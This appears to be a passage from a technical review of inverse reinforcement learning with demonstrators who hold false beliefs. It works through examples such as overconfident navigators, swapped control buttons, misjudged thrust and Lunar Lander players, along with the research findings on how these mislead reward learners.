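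P_n(s′|s,a) ∝ P(s′|s,a)^n

The symbol ∝ means that the results are rescaled to add up to 1. At n = 1 the beliefs are accurate. As n grows, the planner becomes sure that the most likely outcome will happen, and as n falls towards 0, it treats every possible outcome as equally likely. If a step on the ice succeeds 70% of the time and can fail in only one way, then with n = 3 the believed chance of success is 0.343 / (0.343 + 0.027), or 93%. The believed chance that three steps in a row succeed is then 80%, which is what the navigator believes.

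The exponent raises the believed probability of the most likely outcome, whether that outcome is good or bad. If the navigator thought of the crossing as one event with a 30% chance of success, n = 3 would lower the believed chance to 7%, and the navigator would stay at the hut. The same bias can make a person reckless or despairing, depending on how finely they divide up the task.

For optimism and pessimism, Chan and colleagues weight each outcome by how good it is:

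P_ω(s′|s,a) ∝ P(s′|s,a) × exp( ω ( r(s,a,s′) + γ V(s′) ) )

A positive ω makes good outcomes seem more likely, and a negative ω does the opposite. The navigator's belief corresponds to ω = 0.74 and the walker's fear of the ledge to ω = −0.04. The walker's ω is so close to zero because the outcomes on the ledge are 60 points apart.

Under this model, a person's beliefs depend on what the person wants. If the village were worth 1 point instead of 3, the same optimistic navigator would put the chance of reaching it at 47% rather than 80%. A researcher who measured the navigator's beliefs on one trip could not simply reuse them on another trip with different rewards. With the illusion of control, by contrast, the believed odds don't depend on the rewards.

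### When watching is worse than guessing

Chan and colleagues tested these biases on 20 randomly generated tasks, each with ten states, two actions and 64 possible reward functions. The learner used Bayes' rule to update the probability of each reward function after seeing up to 30 of the demonstrator's steps. It was scored by log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the true reward function, so lower is better. A learner that ignored the behaviour and gave all 64 functions equal probability would score 4.16.

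When the learner wrongly assumed a Boltzmann-rational demonstrator, which is similar to the soft-optimal one, it did much worse than a learner with the right model of the bias. Sometimes it did worse than if it had not watched the demonstrator at all. The learner's choice of model affected its results far more than which bias the demonstrator had.

More evidence can strengthen the wrong conclusion. Suppose a learner starts with equal odds that the village is worth 3 or 8, and assumes that the navigator knows the true chance of slipping. After ten trips with eight crossings, the odds are about 9 to 1 in favour of the wrong value. After 100 trips with 80 crossings, they are about 5 billion to 1. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) finds that more demonstrations also do not remove the bias caused by other departures from the assumed model, such as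 a demonstrator who is slightly mistaken about the objective.

Some of the most vivid evidence in Chan and colleagues' paper concerns myopia rather than false beliefs about dynamics. In their worked example, a demonstrator on a grid knows exactly where each move leads but plans only a few steps ahead, so it goes to a small reward without considering a larger one further away. The learner infers that the small reward is nearly as good as the large one. The simulated driving test also used short planning horizons, so the evidence on illusion of control and optimism comes from the random tasks and a small grid.

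A learner may not need to know the exact size of a bias. In many of the tests, a learner that assumed the right type of bias but the wrong value of n or ω still did better than one that assumed Boltzmann rationality. A learner observing the navigator could benefit just from knowing that people on ice tend to be overconfident.

A false belief can even make behaviour more informative, provided the learner knows about it. With 30 steps to observe, the learner did best with optimists at ω = 3.16, followed by demonstrators with n = 0.1, who greatly underestimate their control. It did better with either group than with perfectly rational demonstrators. The grid is a frozen lake of 5 squares by 5, where one move in five goes sideways and falling into a hole loses 10 points. In certain squares beside a hole, a rational demonstrator backs away whether the larger reward lies above or below. An optimist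 takes the chance and heads for the larger reward, which reveals where it is. A learner that assumes accurate beliefs would have to treat that move as a mistake.

### Overconfident and underconfident demonstrators

A learned reward can contain errors and still lead to good plans. In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) evaluated the plans that learned rewards produced. They used 14-by-14 grids in which seven squares carry a reward or a penalty and a move sometimes goes sideways. An overconfident demonstrator overestimates the chance that a move has its most likely result, and so cuts close to penalties. An underconfident demonstrator takes long detours around them.

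After inferring a reward, the researchers planned with it and recorded what percentage of the maximum true reward the plan earned. Most of their learners used a neural network that only approximates planning. The last column of the table shows results with an exact planner instead.

| Demonstrator | Learner assumes no noise | Learner assumes noise | Learner trained on the demonstrator's choices | Exact planner |
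|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 87.3 | 73.9 | 86.9 | 98.1 |
| Overconfident | 87.5 | 70.7 | 82.1 | 97.5 |
| Underconfident | 88.0 | 74.7 | 86.7 | 98.9 |
| Myopic | 82.8 | 77.0 | 81.0 | 87.5 |
| Accurate, noisy | 8.5 | 90.7 | 91.4 | 8.7 |
| Overconfident, noisy | 7.0 | 84.1 | 79.2 | 8.7 |
| Underconfident, noisy | 86.7 | 91.3 | 91.2 | 92.1 |

When demonstrators acted without noise, their false beliefs about slipping hardly affected the score. With the exact planner, overconfidence lowered it by 0.6 points, while myopia lowered it by more than 10. A learner that wrongly assumed no noise did far worse, earning only 8.5% of the possible reward after watching a noisy demonstrator with accurate beliefs. The reward did not drop this far when the noisy demonstrator was underconfident, and it isn't clear why.

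When the demonstrator was noisy and the learner correctly allowed for noise, overconfidence lowered the score from 90.7 for an accurate demonstrator to 84.1. Training the learner on the demonstrator's own choices, in 7,000 tasks with known rewards, did not close the gap.

Shah and colleagues suggest why the assumption of optimality did so well in the tests without noise. If the demonstrator eventually reaches the best square, the learner can identify that square, and a planner that goes there and stays will get nearly the maximum reward. Exaggerating the value of the best square does little damage. The navigator's case is harder because there is a safe alternative to the village, and the exaggeration changes which of the two looks better. The high scores in the tests without noise are compatible with the large errors that Chan and colleagues found, because a learner can be badly wrong about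 how much someone values a place and still be right that it is the best one.

Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025), in *Supervised Reward Inference*, reran the benchmark with 30 trials and a slip chance of 20%. They trained a network to predict the reward directly from a demonstrator's choices, using 5,000 examples with known rewards. It came close to the maximum score for every type of demonstrator, including the overconfident and underconfident ones. The network doesn't need a description of the false belief, but it must be trained on demonstrators who make the same mistake as the one it will later observe.

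### A driver who overlooks ice

People may also underestimate the chance of slipping because they don't notice the ice. Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning*, simulate drivers who plan with a picture of the road that leaves out some objects. Reaching the goal earns 100 points, hitting a parked car loses 100 and ends the trip, and hitting a traffic cone loses 10. Ice carries no reward or penalty, but a car on it slides left or right with probability 0.4. A driver who leaves out the ice plans as if the car will not slide.

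In the researchers' first example, a driver who notices everything avoids both ice patches. A driver with a moderate bias towards ignoring ice drives over the first patch but not the second, and a driver with a strong bias drives over both and risks hitting the parked cars.

In another layout, Banerjee and colleagues recorded 100 trips by a driver with the moderate bias and tested whether IRL could explain them. To make the task easy, they gave the learner all the true rewards. The learner could add one bonus for driving on ice and another for ice between cones, and could adjust the discount factor and the amount of noise. It still fitted the trips poorly. The driver visited two icy patches between cones about equally often, but a planner with the learned reward visited the first and largely avoided the second. The planner also behaved more erratically than the driver and sometimes failed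 to reach the goal.

This doesn't contradict the exact fits described earlier, which need a separate number for every action in every state. The belief distortion on a patch of ice depends on what lies beside it. If a slide in either direction hits a cone, the reward needs a bonus of 0.4 × 10 = 4 points to reproduce the behavior of a driver who overlooks the ice. If a slide hits a parked car just before the goal, the bonus has to be about 0.4 × 200 = 80. A single bonus can't be right for patches with such different surroundings. The simulated driver also chooses again on each trip which objects to notice, so the false belief varies, while the learner has to fit one reward to all the trips.

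Banerjee and colleagues then reversed the problem by fixing the rewards at their true values and inferring what the driver overlooks. Across 1,000 simulated drivers, they recovered the biases about ice and cones well. The bias about parked cars was harder to recover, because overlooking a parked car reduces the reward so much that even drivers inclined to ignore parked cars usually notice them.

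## A user who has the control buttons mixed up

The walker and the navigator knew where their actions were supposed to lead but misjudged the odds. Someone operating a machine can make the more basic mistake of confusing which control does what.

A user moves along a corridor of five cells, numbered from left to right, with a wall at each end. The left button always moves the user one cell left and the right button one cell right, but a press into a wall does nothing. Each turn in cell 5 is worth 5 points, and turns in the other cells are worth nothing. As with the commuter, γ = 0.9.

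The user starts in cell 3, wants to be in cell 5 and believes that the buttons are swapped. So the user presses left, moves to cell 2, presses left again and reaches the wall in cell 1, then keeps pressing left and expecting to move right. Starting in cell 5 would not help, because a user who tried to stay there by pushing against the right-hand wall would press left and move away from the goal.

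### The learner ranks the cells backwards

The user's values V_b are the same as those of someone with accurate beliefs, because every cell is as easy to reach as the user thinks, just with the other button. The values rise from 32.9 in cell 1 to 50.1 in cell 5. By contrast, the walker undervalued the ledge and the navigator overvalued the ice.

In cell 3, the user expects the left button to lead to cell 4, which is worth 45.1, but it leads to cell 2, which is worth 36.5. The belief distortion is 0.9 × (45.1 − 36.5) = 7.7. A learner that fits a separate reward for every button in every cell would infer that pressing left in cell 3 is itself worth 7.7 points to the user and that pressing right is worth −7.7.

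A learner with one number per cell cannot represent a liking for a button, so it has to infer a liking for a place. How often the user presses each button depends on the difference in value between the two neighbouring cells. The user has the neighbours the wrong way round, so the learner gets every difference with the wrong sign. Its values are

v_L(s) = C − V_b(s)

where C is any constant. These values reproduce the user's presses exactly, including the occasional slips of a soft-optimal user, but they rank the cells in reverse order. The learned reward makes cell 1 a spurious goal, 6.2 points a turn better than cell 5, when it is really 5 points worse.

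An assistant that planned with this reward and operated the buttons correctly would take the user to cell 1 and stay there, earning nothing. Someone who pressed buttons at random would spend a fifth of the time in cell 5 and average 1 point a turn.

### Confusion in one part of the corridor

Suppose the user understands the buttons in cells 1 to 3 but believes they are swapped from cell 4 onwards. The user presses right in cell 3 and moves to cell 4, then presses left, expecting to reach the goal in cell 5, and moves back to cell 3. The user keeps moving between these two cells and hardly ever reaches the goal, although pressing right once in cell 4 would be enough.

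The table shows what a learner with one number per cell infers from each user. Only the differences between cells matter, so each column sets cell 1 to zero. The last column fits the user's presses in cells 1 to 4 exactly but does not account for presses in cell 5, which this user almost never reaches.

| Cell | True reward | Learned if the user believes the buttons are swapped everywhere | Learned if the user believes they are swapped from cell 4 onwards |
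|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | −3.6 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | −4.4 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | −5.2 | 8.6 |
| 5 | 5 | −6.2 | −9.5 |

With the partial confusion, the learner gets the first three cells exactly right. But it rewards the cell where the user gets stuck and penalises the one the user was trying to reach, because the user keeps approaching cell 5 and turning back. An assistant with this reward would shuttle between cells 3 and 4 as the user does.

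Users could plausibly mix up real controls in this way. *Giving Sense to Inputs* (2025) tries to make a robot arm easier to steer with a joystick. A forward push moves the arm forward in some positions and up in others, to match what people expect near tables and walls. A user who didn't notice the change would understand the joystick correctly in one region but not in the other.

### The experiment with scrambled controls

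Reddy and colleagues tested reward learning with confused users in simulation. Their grid measures 7 squares by 7, and four buttons move the user one square up, down, left or right without fail. Any of the 49 squares can be the target, so there are 49 tasks. Reaching the target earns a large bonus, moving closer to it earns a small reward, and leaving the grid brings a large penalty. An attempt lasts at most 100 steps.

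The researchers randomly scrambled the simulated user's beliefs about what the four buttons did, in the same way on every square, so the user might press "left" and go down. Otherwise it planned nearly optimally for the controls it believed it had.

Three learners then tried to infer the reward, each using one number per square:

- A standard learner used maximum causal entropy IRL and assumed that the user knew the true dynamics.
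- An informed learner used the same algorithm with believed dynamics that the researchers had estimated beforehand, from the user's behaviour on tasks with known rewards.
- A joint learner estimated the reward and the believed dynamics together.

The researchers scored each learner by finding the best policy for its learned reward and measuring how much true reward that policy collected. This is a sensible test for an assistant because it measures what the user would get, but it doesn't measure how far the learned reward values are from the true ones. The comparison covers ten random tasks, with ten random seeds for each.

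The standard learner failed to learn the reward, while the informed learner recovered it accurately. The joint learner beat a policy that moved at random but did much worse than the informed learner. Reddy and colleagues report these results as curves over 50 steps of fitting and give no final scores in the text, so the ranking is more certain than the size of the gaps.

Some button mix-ups on a grid have a similar effect to the swap in the corridor. If the user has only left and right swapped, its up and down moves still work, so it reaches the correct row and then moves sideways away from the target. A learner that sees this will tend to infer that the goal is in the correct row but at the wrong end. Unlike the corridor, the grid has no walls, so a policy that follows the user's drift too far will leave the grid and incur the penalty.

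Other scrambles produce behaviour that no reward of this form can explain. If every button is a quarter-turn off, the user goes up when it means to go right, left when it means to go up, and so on. It circles the target without reaching it. A planner with one number per square walks clockwise round a loop only if, at every square, the next square has a higher value than the previous one. The values would have to keep rising all the way round and still end where they began, which is impossible, so the standard learner can only fit such a user badly.

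By contrast, the learner fits the corridor user's actions perfectly but infers the wrong goal. The published scores combine all the scrambles, so we can't tell from them how often the standard learner failed in each way.

### Why the joint learner struggled

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Simultaneous Estimation of Rewards and Dynamics* (2016) had already posed the problem of estimating the reward, the believed dynamics and the true dynamics together, and warned that a wrong model of the dynamics can distort the reward estimate. According to Reddy and colleagues, however, its algorithm and experiments kept the believed dynamics equal to the true dynamics. Their joint learner is a variant that allows the two to differ.

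The corridor suggests why this freedom does not help much by itself. A user who wants cell 5 but has the buttons swapped could make the same presses as one who wants cell 1 and has them right. The equation v_L = C − V_b shows that the two explanations can fit equally well, so watching more trips to the same unknown goal will not distinguish them. The researcher can tell them apart with a single trip to a known goal, because a user who is asked to go to cell 5 and presses left clearly has the buttons swapped.

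The same ambiguity has arisen in a working system. *Exploiting Task Constraints for Self-Calibrated Brain-Machine Interface Control Using Error-Related Potentials* (Iturrate, Grizou and colleagues, 2015) describes an experiment in which eight people watched a cursor move around a 5-by-5 grid. Each person knew the target and silently judged whether each move was right or wrong, while electrodes recorded the brain's response. The users were not confused, but the computer was given neither the target nor the labels showing which brain signals meant "right" and which meant "wrong".

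If the computer swaps the two labels, a target in the opposite corner can explain the signals equally well. To tell the two explanations apart, Iturrate and colleagues used a fifth cursor action, which indicated that the cursor had reached the goal, and the fact that "wrong" signals have more power on average. This gave participants usable control from the start of the experiment, without a separate calibration.

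A "done" button in the corridor would also help show whether a user at the left-hand wall wanted cell 1 or had the control buttons mixed up. A user who wanted cell 1 would press it, but one who was trying to reach cell 5 could see that they were in the wrong cell and would not.

### Would a person stay confused?

The simulated user never learns from its mistakes, which is the least realistic part of the experiment. In the public reviews of Reddy and colleagues' paper, one of the three reviewers asked how the user could keep its false belief. If the user saw where each button press led, it would find out how the controls were scrambled.

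In the corridor, the buttons never fail, so one press is enough to show that they aren't swapped. Even with unreliable buttons, a user who updated properly would soon drop the belief. Suppose one press in five goes the wrong way, and the user starts out 99% sure that the buttons are swapped. Each move that contradicts this belief is four times as likely if the labels are correct as if the buttons are swapped. After four such moves in a row, the user would think the buttons probably weren't swapped.

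Reddy and colleagues defend the assumption of a fixed belief for cases like remote control of a robot, where a user has had some practice but still finds the system unintuitive. That seems reasonable for a complicated machine, but less so for four buttons. The reviewer suggested that the user might instead know the controls but be unable to pick the right button in time. If the wrong presses are the same, a standard learner will infer the same wrong goal. But telling the user what the buttons do would immediately correct a false belief, and wouldn't help someone who already knows the controls.

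People might also respond erratically to strange controls. *First Contact* (2022), which studies interfaces that must interpret arbitrary signals from a user, assumes that people partly adapt to any interface and that an unintuitive one, such as a keyboard with scrambled keys, makes their commands noisier. If the user in the corridor pressed both buttons equally often, the learner would infer that all five cells are equally good. An assistant would then have no basis for choosing a destination, which is a much milder failure than going to the wrong end.

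### How wrong the user has to be

Another reviewer objected that the paper assumes a severe error and then shows that standard IRL cannot cope with it, and asked what would happen if the beliefs were only slightly wrong. The corridor gives a simple answer for uncertainty about the buttons. Suppose the user thinks that each press has a probability q of moving the opposite way, when in fact the buttons always work. The learner's values are then

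v_L(s) = C + (1 − 2q) V_b(s)

At q = 0.1, the learner multiplies the differences between the user's values by 0.8, so it still puts the goal in cell 5 but underestimates how much the user wants to be there. At q = 0.5, the differences vanish. Above 0.5, which includes the complete swap at q = 1, they change sign and the learner puts the goal at the other end.

Small doubts about which way a button works are therefore fairly harmless, but in the walker's case, an error of 9 percentage points about the chance of a fall was enough to create a large false penalty. Reddy and colleagues tested only users who were certain of their mixed-up beliefs about the controls, so their experiment shows that standard IRL can fail badly, but not how confused a user must be for that to happen.

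The same reviewer called the comparison with standard IRL "kinda unfair" because the methods make such different assumptions, and asked for a learner that estimates rewards and beliefs about dynamics together. The published paper includes one, and its poor score partly answers the objection. But the informed learner still had an advantage over both rivals, because only it could use behaviour on tasks with known rewards. In a related test of how well the method recovers beliefs, on the same grid, the researchers collected 1,000 demonstrations for each known task.

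The informed learner also faced the easier kind of confusion. There are only 24 ways to assign four moves to four buttons, and when a user has the same confusion everywhere, every square gives evidence about the same assignment. The related test also included users whose confusion varied from square to square, and their beliefs were much harder to recover. The reward-learning experiment left those users out, so it doesn't show whether the informed learner would have worked for a user like the one who gets stuck in cell 4.

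### Whether the situation arises in practice

The reviewer who asked about persistence also doubted that the reward-learning application matters much. It needs someone whose reward is unknown, who is willing to demonstrate other tasks first, and whose beliefs are far from the truth. The second condition, demonstrating other tasks, seems fairly easy to meet with brain-computer interfaces. Iturrate and colleagues note that most of them already start with a calibration phase, which users often have to repeat, and assigned targets would fit into such a session. The condition is harder to meet when a learner only has old records, such as a commuter's trips, because nobody can assign destinations for trips already taken.

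Even in a calibration session, the researcher has to know what the person is trying to maximise. The reviewer pointed out that this objective is easy to specify in a video game but harder in a real application. A user told to reach cell 5 may also want to get there quickly or avoid looking foolish, and the learner would attribute the effects of those wishes to beliefs about the buttons.

Mixing up the buttons is also an unusually simple mistake. Schwarzer and colleagues observe that real people behave suboptimally in many ways at once. A person with a new joystick may misunderstand it, react late and plan only a few steps ahead. The informed learner attributes every error except random noise to false beliefs, so it could infer strange beliefs about the controls from what was really a slow reaction.

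A third reviewer noticed that the introduction presents the paper largely as work on IRL, but the experiments mostly test assistance, including the study of people playing a lunar-landing game. The reviewer proposed an experiment in which players would pursue a different objective, such as hovering, so that a learner could try to infer it. The published paper does not include that experiment, and all its evidence about learned rewards comes from simulated users.

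## Pilots who misjudge thrust and gravity

A pilot who knows what every control does can still be wrong about how strongly the craft responds. Suppose a pilot wants to stop a craft at a target 10 metres away and has one push to do it. The pilot believes each unit of push moves the craft 1 metre, but it really moves it 0.8 metres. The pilot doesn't mind effort, so they push with 10 units, and the craft stops at 8 metres.

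If a learner assumes the pilot's beliefs are accurate and can adjust its estimate of the target, it infers that the target is at 8 metres, because a pilot who knew the thrust and pushed this hard would have been aiming there.

### An apparent cost of effort

If the learner knows that the target is at 10 metres, it needs some other reason for the short push, and effort is an obvious one. Tian, Tomizuka and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Modeling and Influencing the Dynamics of Human Learning*, model a person steering a robot as someone who minimises the squared distance from the goal plus a weighted penalty on squared effort. Suppose our learner uses a reward of this kind. Let m be the distance that a unit of push really moves the craft. The learner assumes that the pilot chose the push u to minimise

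(10 − m u)² + w u²

and looks for the effort weight w that makes the recorded push the best one. Setting the derivative to zero gives

w = m (10 − m u) / u

With m = 0.8 and u = 10, the inferred weight is 0.8 × 2 / 10 = 0.16. The true weight is zero, so the learner has inferred an aversion to effort that the pilot does not have.

The pilot chose the push by dividing the distance by m_b, the believed effect of one unit. Substituting this into the formula gives

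w = m (m_b − m)

The inferred effort weight doesn't depend on the distance to the target. A pilot 20 metres away pushes with 20 units, stops after 16 metres and appears to have the same effort weight of 0.16, so watching more trips only seems to confirm that weight. Watching a second push doesn't help either. A pilot with 2 metres left pushes with 2 units, and so does a planner that has the learned weight and considers one push at a time.

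The two wrong rewards give different results when the engine changes. The table shows where a planner with an accurate model of the new engine would stop the craft.

| Metres moved per unit of push | True reward | Target at 8 metres | Effort weight of 0.16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8, as recorded | 10 | 8 | 8 |
| 2 | 10 | 8 | 9.6 |
| 0.4 | 10 | 8 | 5 |

The false effort weight hardly matters when the engine is powerful, but an assistant that uses it with a weak engine stops halfway, even though the pilot would willingly have made more effort.

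The pilot may instead underestimate thrust, believing that a unit of push moves the craft 0.8 metres when it really moves it 1 metre. To reach a target at 10 metres, the pilot pushes with 12.5 units and overshoots to 12.5 metres. A learner that is free to choose the target places it at 12.5 metres, while one that knows the target infers an effort weight of 1 × (0.8 − 1) = −0.2, as if the pilot enjoyed pushing. Giving this weight to an assistant is dangerous because, if the engine weakens to 0.4 metres per unit, the bonus for pushing harder outgrows the penalty for missing the target, and the assistant will push as hard as the engine allows.

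Many learners rule out negative effort weights. Such a learner would infer a weight of zero, which happens to be correct, but it would then predict a push of 10 units when the recorded push was 12.5. The poor fit would at least be a warning, as in the case of the navigator whose goal value had an upper limit.

### A user who ignores inertia

The craft in this example stops when the push ends, but a real spacecraft keeps moving. Reddy and colleagues simulated a user who doesn't know this. The user steers a point around a one-unit-wide square with four arrow keys. Each keypress changes the point's speed by 0.01 per step, and the point keeps its new speed, but the user believes that each keypress moves the point by 0.01 and that it then stops.

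For example, suppose the point moves along a single axis and starts at rest, 0.32 from the target. The user presses towards the target at every step, so the point keeps speeding up. An attempt succeeds if the point comes within 0.02 of the target, but the point is moving so fast that a single step takes it from 0.28 to 0.36 from its start, past the target. The user then presses the other way, but the point takes nine more steps to stop and ends up 0.49 beyond the target, further away than it started. In the experiment, the simulated user's paths either swung back and forth around the target or left the square.

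A planner that accounted for inertia would slow down enough to avoid overshooting the target. A learner that assumes the user understands inertia therefore has to find another explanation for why the user doesn't slow down. If it can include speed in the reward, it will probably infer that the user likes going fast, and if it can adjust only the target's location, it may place the target too far away.

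Reddy and colleagues gave their algorithm the target in each of 49 tasks, so it didn't have to infer a reward from this user. It used 1,000 demonstrations of each task to infer what the user believed, and correctly found that the user expected to control speed directly, with no inertia. With assistance based on these beliefs, the user tended to go straight to the target. The test was easier than it would be with a person, because the equations the researchers fitted, which had eight adjustable numbers, could express the user's false belief exactly.

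### What people get wrong about motion

Reddy and colleagues based their simulated user on a well-known psychology experiment, which Hong and colleagues also cite as evidence that people underestimate inertia. Caramazza, McCloskey and Green (1981) showed students diagrams of a ball swinging on a cord and asked them to draw its path if someone cut the cord. Many of the drawings were badly wrong. About a third of the students thought that a ball released at the end of its swing would follow a curve, when it would actually drop straight down. The ball isn't moving at that point, so these students gave it sideways motion it doesn't have, which is hard to describe as underestimating inertia.

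Later work casts doubt on how much such drawings reveal about how people act. Smith, Battaglia and Vul, in *Different Physical Intuitions Exist Between Tasks, Not Domains*, gave 32 students the same drawing problem after two computer tasks with a swinging ball. In one task, students moved a bucket to catch the ball after a knife cut the cord. In the other, they chose when to cut the cord so the ball would fall into a fixed bucket. The screen hid the falling ball, so students had to predict its path.

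Only 22% of the students drew roughly correct paths. But when they caught and released the ball, a model with accurate physics and some uncertainty best described 75% of them. A model with wrong physics better described the rest, yet none of them drew the kind of path that model predicted for them. No student drew the path predicted by medieval "impetus" theory, in which the ball continues along its arc for a while and then falls straight down. In 1981, only 11% had done so.

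Seeing the ball move may explain part of the difference. Kaiser, Proffitt and Anderson (1985), in *Judgments of natural and anomalous trajectories*, found that adults judged the path of a ball leaving a curved tube more accurately when they watched the event than when they looked at still pictures. However, when Smith and colleagues let people watch the pendulum swing before drawing, the drawings changed only because people had a better idea of the ball's speed, not because they understood the physics better.

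*Grounding Intuitive Physics in Perceptual Experience*, a review of this research, reports a similar split: people who expect heavy objects to fall faster than light ones make that mistake when they predict a fall they cannot see, but it doesn't affect their timing when they catch a falling ball.

A researcher who wants to correct a learned reward for false beliefs therefore can't simply ask the demonstrator to draw or describe what will happen, because the answer may reflect a belief that the demonstrator doesn't use when acting. A reward learner could also mistake uncertainty for a preference. In Smith and colleagues' experiment, students tended to place the bucket too close to the centre of the screen, and the researchers' model reproduced this bias by combining correct laws of motion with uncertainty about the scene. A learner that assumed the students knew exactly where the ball would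 land might infer that they liked the centre.

Pilots may still have inaccurate beliefs. Most people have spent their lives catching things under ordinary gravity but have never flown a spacecraft with three engines. Some physical misjudgements also persist in realistic settings. In *Tangled Physics*, Croom and Firestone (2024) showed people pairs of common knots and asked which was stronger. People could see how each knot was tied but failed to pick out the stronger one, even from photographs and videos.

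### Twelve people playing Lunar Lander

Reddy and colleagues also studied people playing the video game Lunar Lander. Players fire a main engine and two side thrusters to bring a spacecraft down between two flags without crashing, flying out of bounds or running out of time. The flags can be in any of nine places. Twelve participants made 9 to 18 practice attempts, then 45 attempts with assistance and 45 without, in an order that varied between participants.

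The researchers looked for a version of the game's physics under which the players' unassisted choices would have made sense. Seven numbers, including engine power and game speed, control the physics. They tried 100 random settings and found that game speed mattered far more than the rest, so they then varied it alone. The best fit was a game slower than the real one. A slower game has weaker forces and gentler motion, which is consistent with the researchers' impression that players flew as though they underestimated gravity.

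When a player presses a key, the assistance program calculates what that key would do in the slower game, then takes the action with the most similar effect in the real one. With this help, players had significantly more successful landings and significantly fewer crashes, and the craft moved 30% more slowly on average. On a scale from 1 to 7, players rated the statement "My intended actions were carried out" an average of 2.75 without assistance and 5.25 with it.

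Because the study tested only assistance, the researchers did not infer rewards from these players. They assumed that players wanted what the game rewards, which penalizes speed, tilt and moving away from the flags, and inferred the players' beliefs from that assumption. A player who came down fast for fun would therefore seem to believe that the game was slower than it was.

A standard learner would probably treat these players as knowing the physics, so it would tend to infer from their repeated crashes that they didn't much mind crashing.

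### Slow reactions

A player with accurate beliefs might also crash because of slow reactions. *Instability and Information* (2015) reports that people take about 190 milliseconds on average to respond to a simple visual signal, and longer for more complex tasks. *MIMo grows! Simulating body and sensory development in a multimodal infant model* (2025) puts adults' fastest reactions at around 200 milliseconds.

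Suppose a lander is falling at a steady 10 metres a second and needs 30 metres to brake to a stop. A player who knows this but reacts 0.2 seconds late starts braking at 28 metres. So does a player who reacts instantly but thinks braking is about 7% stronger than it is. Reddy and colleagues' model of the player has no reaction delay, so it can only account for the late braking as a false belief about the physics. A natural candidate is the belief that the game runs slower than it does, because a player responding to an old image of the screen acts as if the craft had moved less than it has.

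Delays can cause errors of this kind. In the steering game in *WheelCon* (2018), the experimenters delayed the effect of the player's steering by up to 0.75 seconds, and the error grew linearly with the delay. But a model can fit behaviour well and still be wrong about its cause. *Sustained sensorimotor control as intermittent decisions about prediction errors* (2017) simulates a person who follows a target on a screen with separate bursts of movement, and concludes that a model of smooth, continuous control would fit that behaviour very well.

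The success of the assistance doesn't show whether players expected a slower game or had slow reactions. The assistance made the craft respond more gently, which suits players who expect a slower game and also gives slow players more time to react. The rate at which players switched between actions fits both explanations too. It was 18 times a minute without assistance and 84 with it. So players could press the keys fast enough, but they may have been slow to notice what the craft was doing and decide how to respond.

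Reddy and colleagues also suggest that people may know the real physics but use a simplified version because they can't plan with the real one quickly enough.

Two experiments, neither of which Reddy and colleagues ran, could help to separate these explanations. The game could pause before every decision, which would help players whose only problem is slow reactions but would not correct a false belief about gravity. Or players could practise braking from different speeds. At 20 metres a second, the lander needs 120 metres to stop. The player with the slow reactions starts braking 4 metres late, while the player who overestimates the braking by 7% starts 8 metres late.

 

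After each participant finished, the researchers fitted the physics using only that person's unassisted attempts and checked that the result matched the one from earlier players. Slow reactions would produce such a match, because reaction times are similar from person to person. But people who had never flown a lander might also have the same wrong expectations of it.

### Where did the pilot mean to land?

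Hong and colleagues used the same game to test reward learning. In their version, the landing pad can be anywhere along the ground, and its horizontal position is the unknown reward. The learner watches a pilot fly and must infer which of 32 positions the pilot was trying to land on. This is the push example with gravity added and a learner that can change its estimate of the target.

In one experiment, simulated pilots had false beliefs about how much a unit of engine power accelerates the craft. The researchers trained a separate pilot for each false value, so each flew nearly optimally for the engine it believed it had. The learner assumed the pilot's beliefs were accurate and estimated the landing pad's position from 10,000 observations at a time. The error in this estimate grew as the pilot's behaviour diverged from that of a pilot with accurate beliefs, as it had in the researchers'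 grids with lava.

The paper describes pilots that don't fly far enough sideways to reach the pad, but it is inconsistent about why. The main text implies that they overestimate the engine's thrust, while the appendix states that they underestimate it. The push example supports the main text. A pilot who overestimates thrust uses too little power and lands short of the pad, so the learner places the pad too close. If the pilot instead underestimates thrust and uses too much power, the learner places the pad too far away. The error should be smaller than with a single push because the pilot can see the craft's position and correct its course on the way down.

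In the next experiment, Hong and colleagues stopped the pilots' training early, at various points, and gave the learner the flights of each half-trained pilot. The error in the pad's position again grew with the difference in behaviour. These pilots have no explicit beliefs about the engine, because their training teaches them directly which actions lead to high reward. They can fly badly for many reasons, so the result concerns lack of skill in general. Their training also ends before the learner receives their flights, whereas a person may keep improving from one flight to the next.

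In their last experiment, Hong and colleagues collected flights from ten people and trained a network to imitate them. The network tended to crash before it had moved far enough sideways, especially when the pad was away from the middle. The researchers attribute this to people failing to account for gravity, although slow reactions could again have contributed. A learner that assumes the pilot is competent would tend to infer that the pad is closer to the middle than it is.

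The researchers then gradually improved the learner's model of the human pilot by mixing the imitation into the near-optimal pilot it had assumed at first. The error in the pad's estimated position fell steadily as the imitation's share rose. Some improvement was inevitable, because at the end of the scale the learner's model and the demonstrator are the same. The steadiness of the fall is more useful, because it gave no sign that a nearly correct model could still produce a terrible estimate.

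This is closer to inferring rewards from people than anything in Reddy and colleagues' study. But the learner's data came from an imitation built from ten people's pooled flights, and the imitation may make mistakes the people did not make.

### Pilots who get better with practice

All of these demonstrators have fixed beliefs, and Tian and colleagues note that most work on learning people's rewards also assumes fixed beliefs. But a real pilot who keeps stopping short will notice. Suppose the pilot in the push example halves the error in the believed thrust after every attempt.

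| Attempt | Believed metres per unit | Craft stops at | Effort weight inferred from this attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.000 | 8.0 | 0.16 |
| 2 | 0.900 | 8.9 | 0.08 |
| 3 | 0.850 | 9.4 | 0.04 |
| 4 | 0.825 | 9.7 | 0.02 |

A learner that fits one reward to all four attempts will infer an intermediate effort weight that matches none of them, while one that lets the reward change between attempts will infer that the pilot is getting less lazy. The steady decline in the inferred weight is useful evidence of a false belief, since there is no obvious reason for a real dislike of effort to halve with each attempt.

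Not everyone learns this steadily. Tian and colleagues simulated some people who revise their beliefs a little after every observation, and others who ignore observations that aren't surprising enough. If the pilot in the table stopped noticing errors after the third attempt, the apparent effort weight would stay at 0.04 however many more attempts the algorithm observed.

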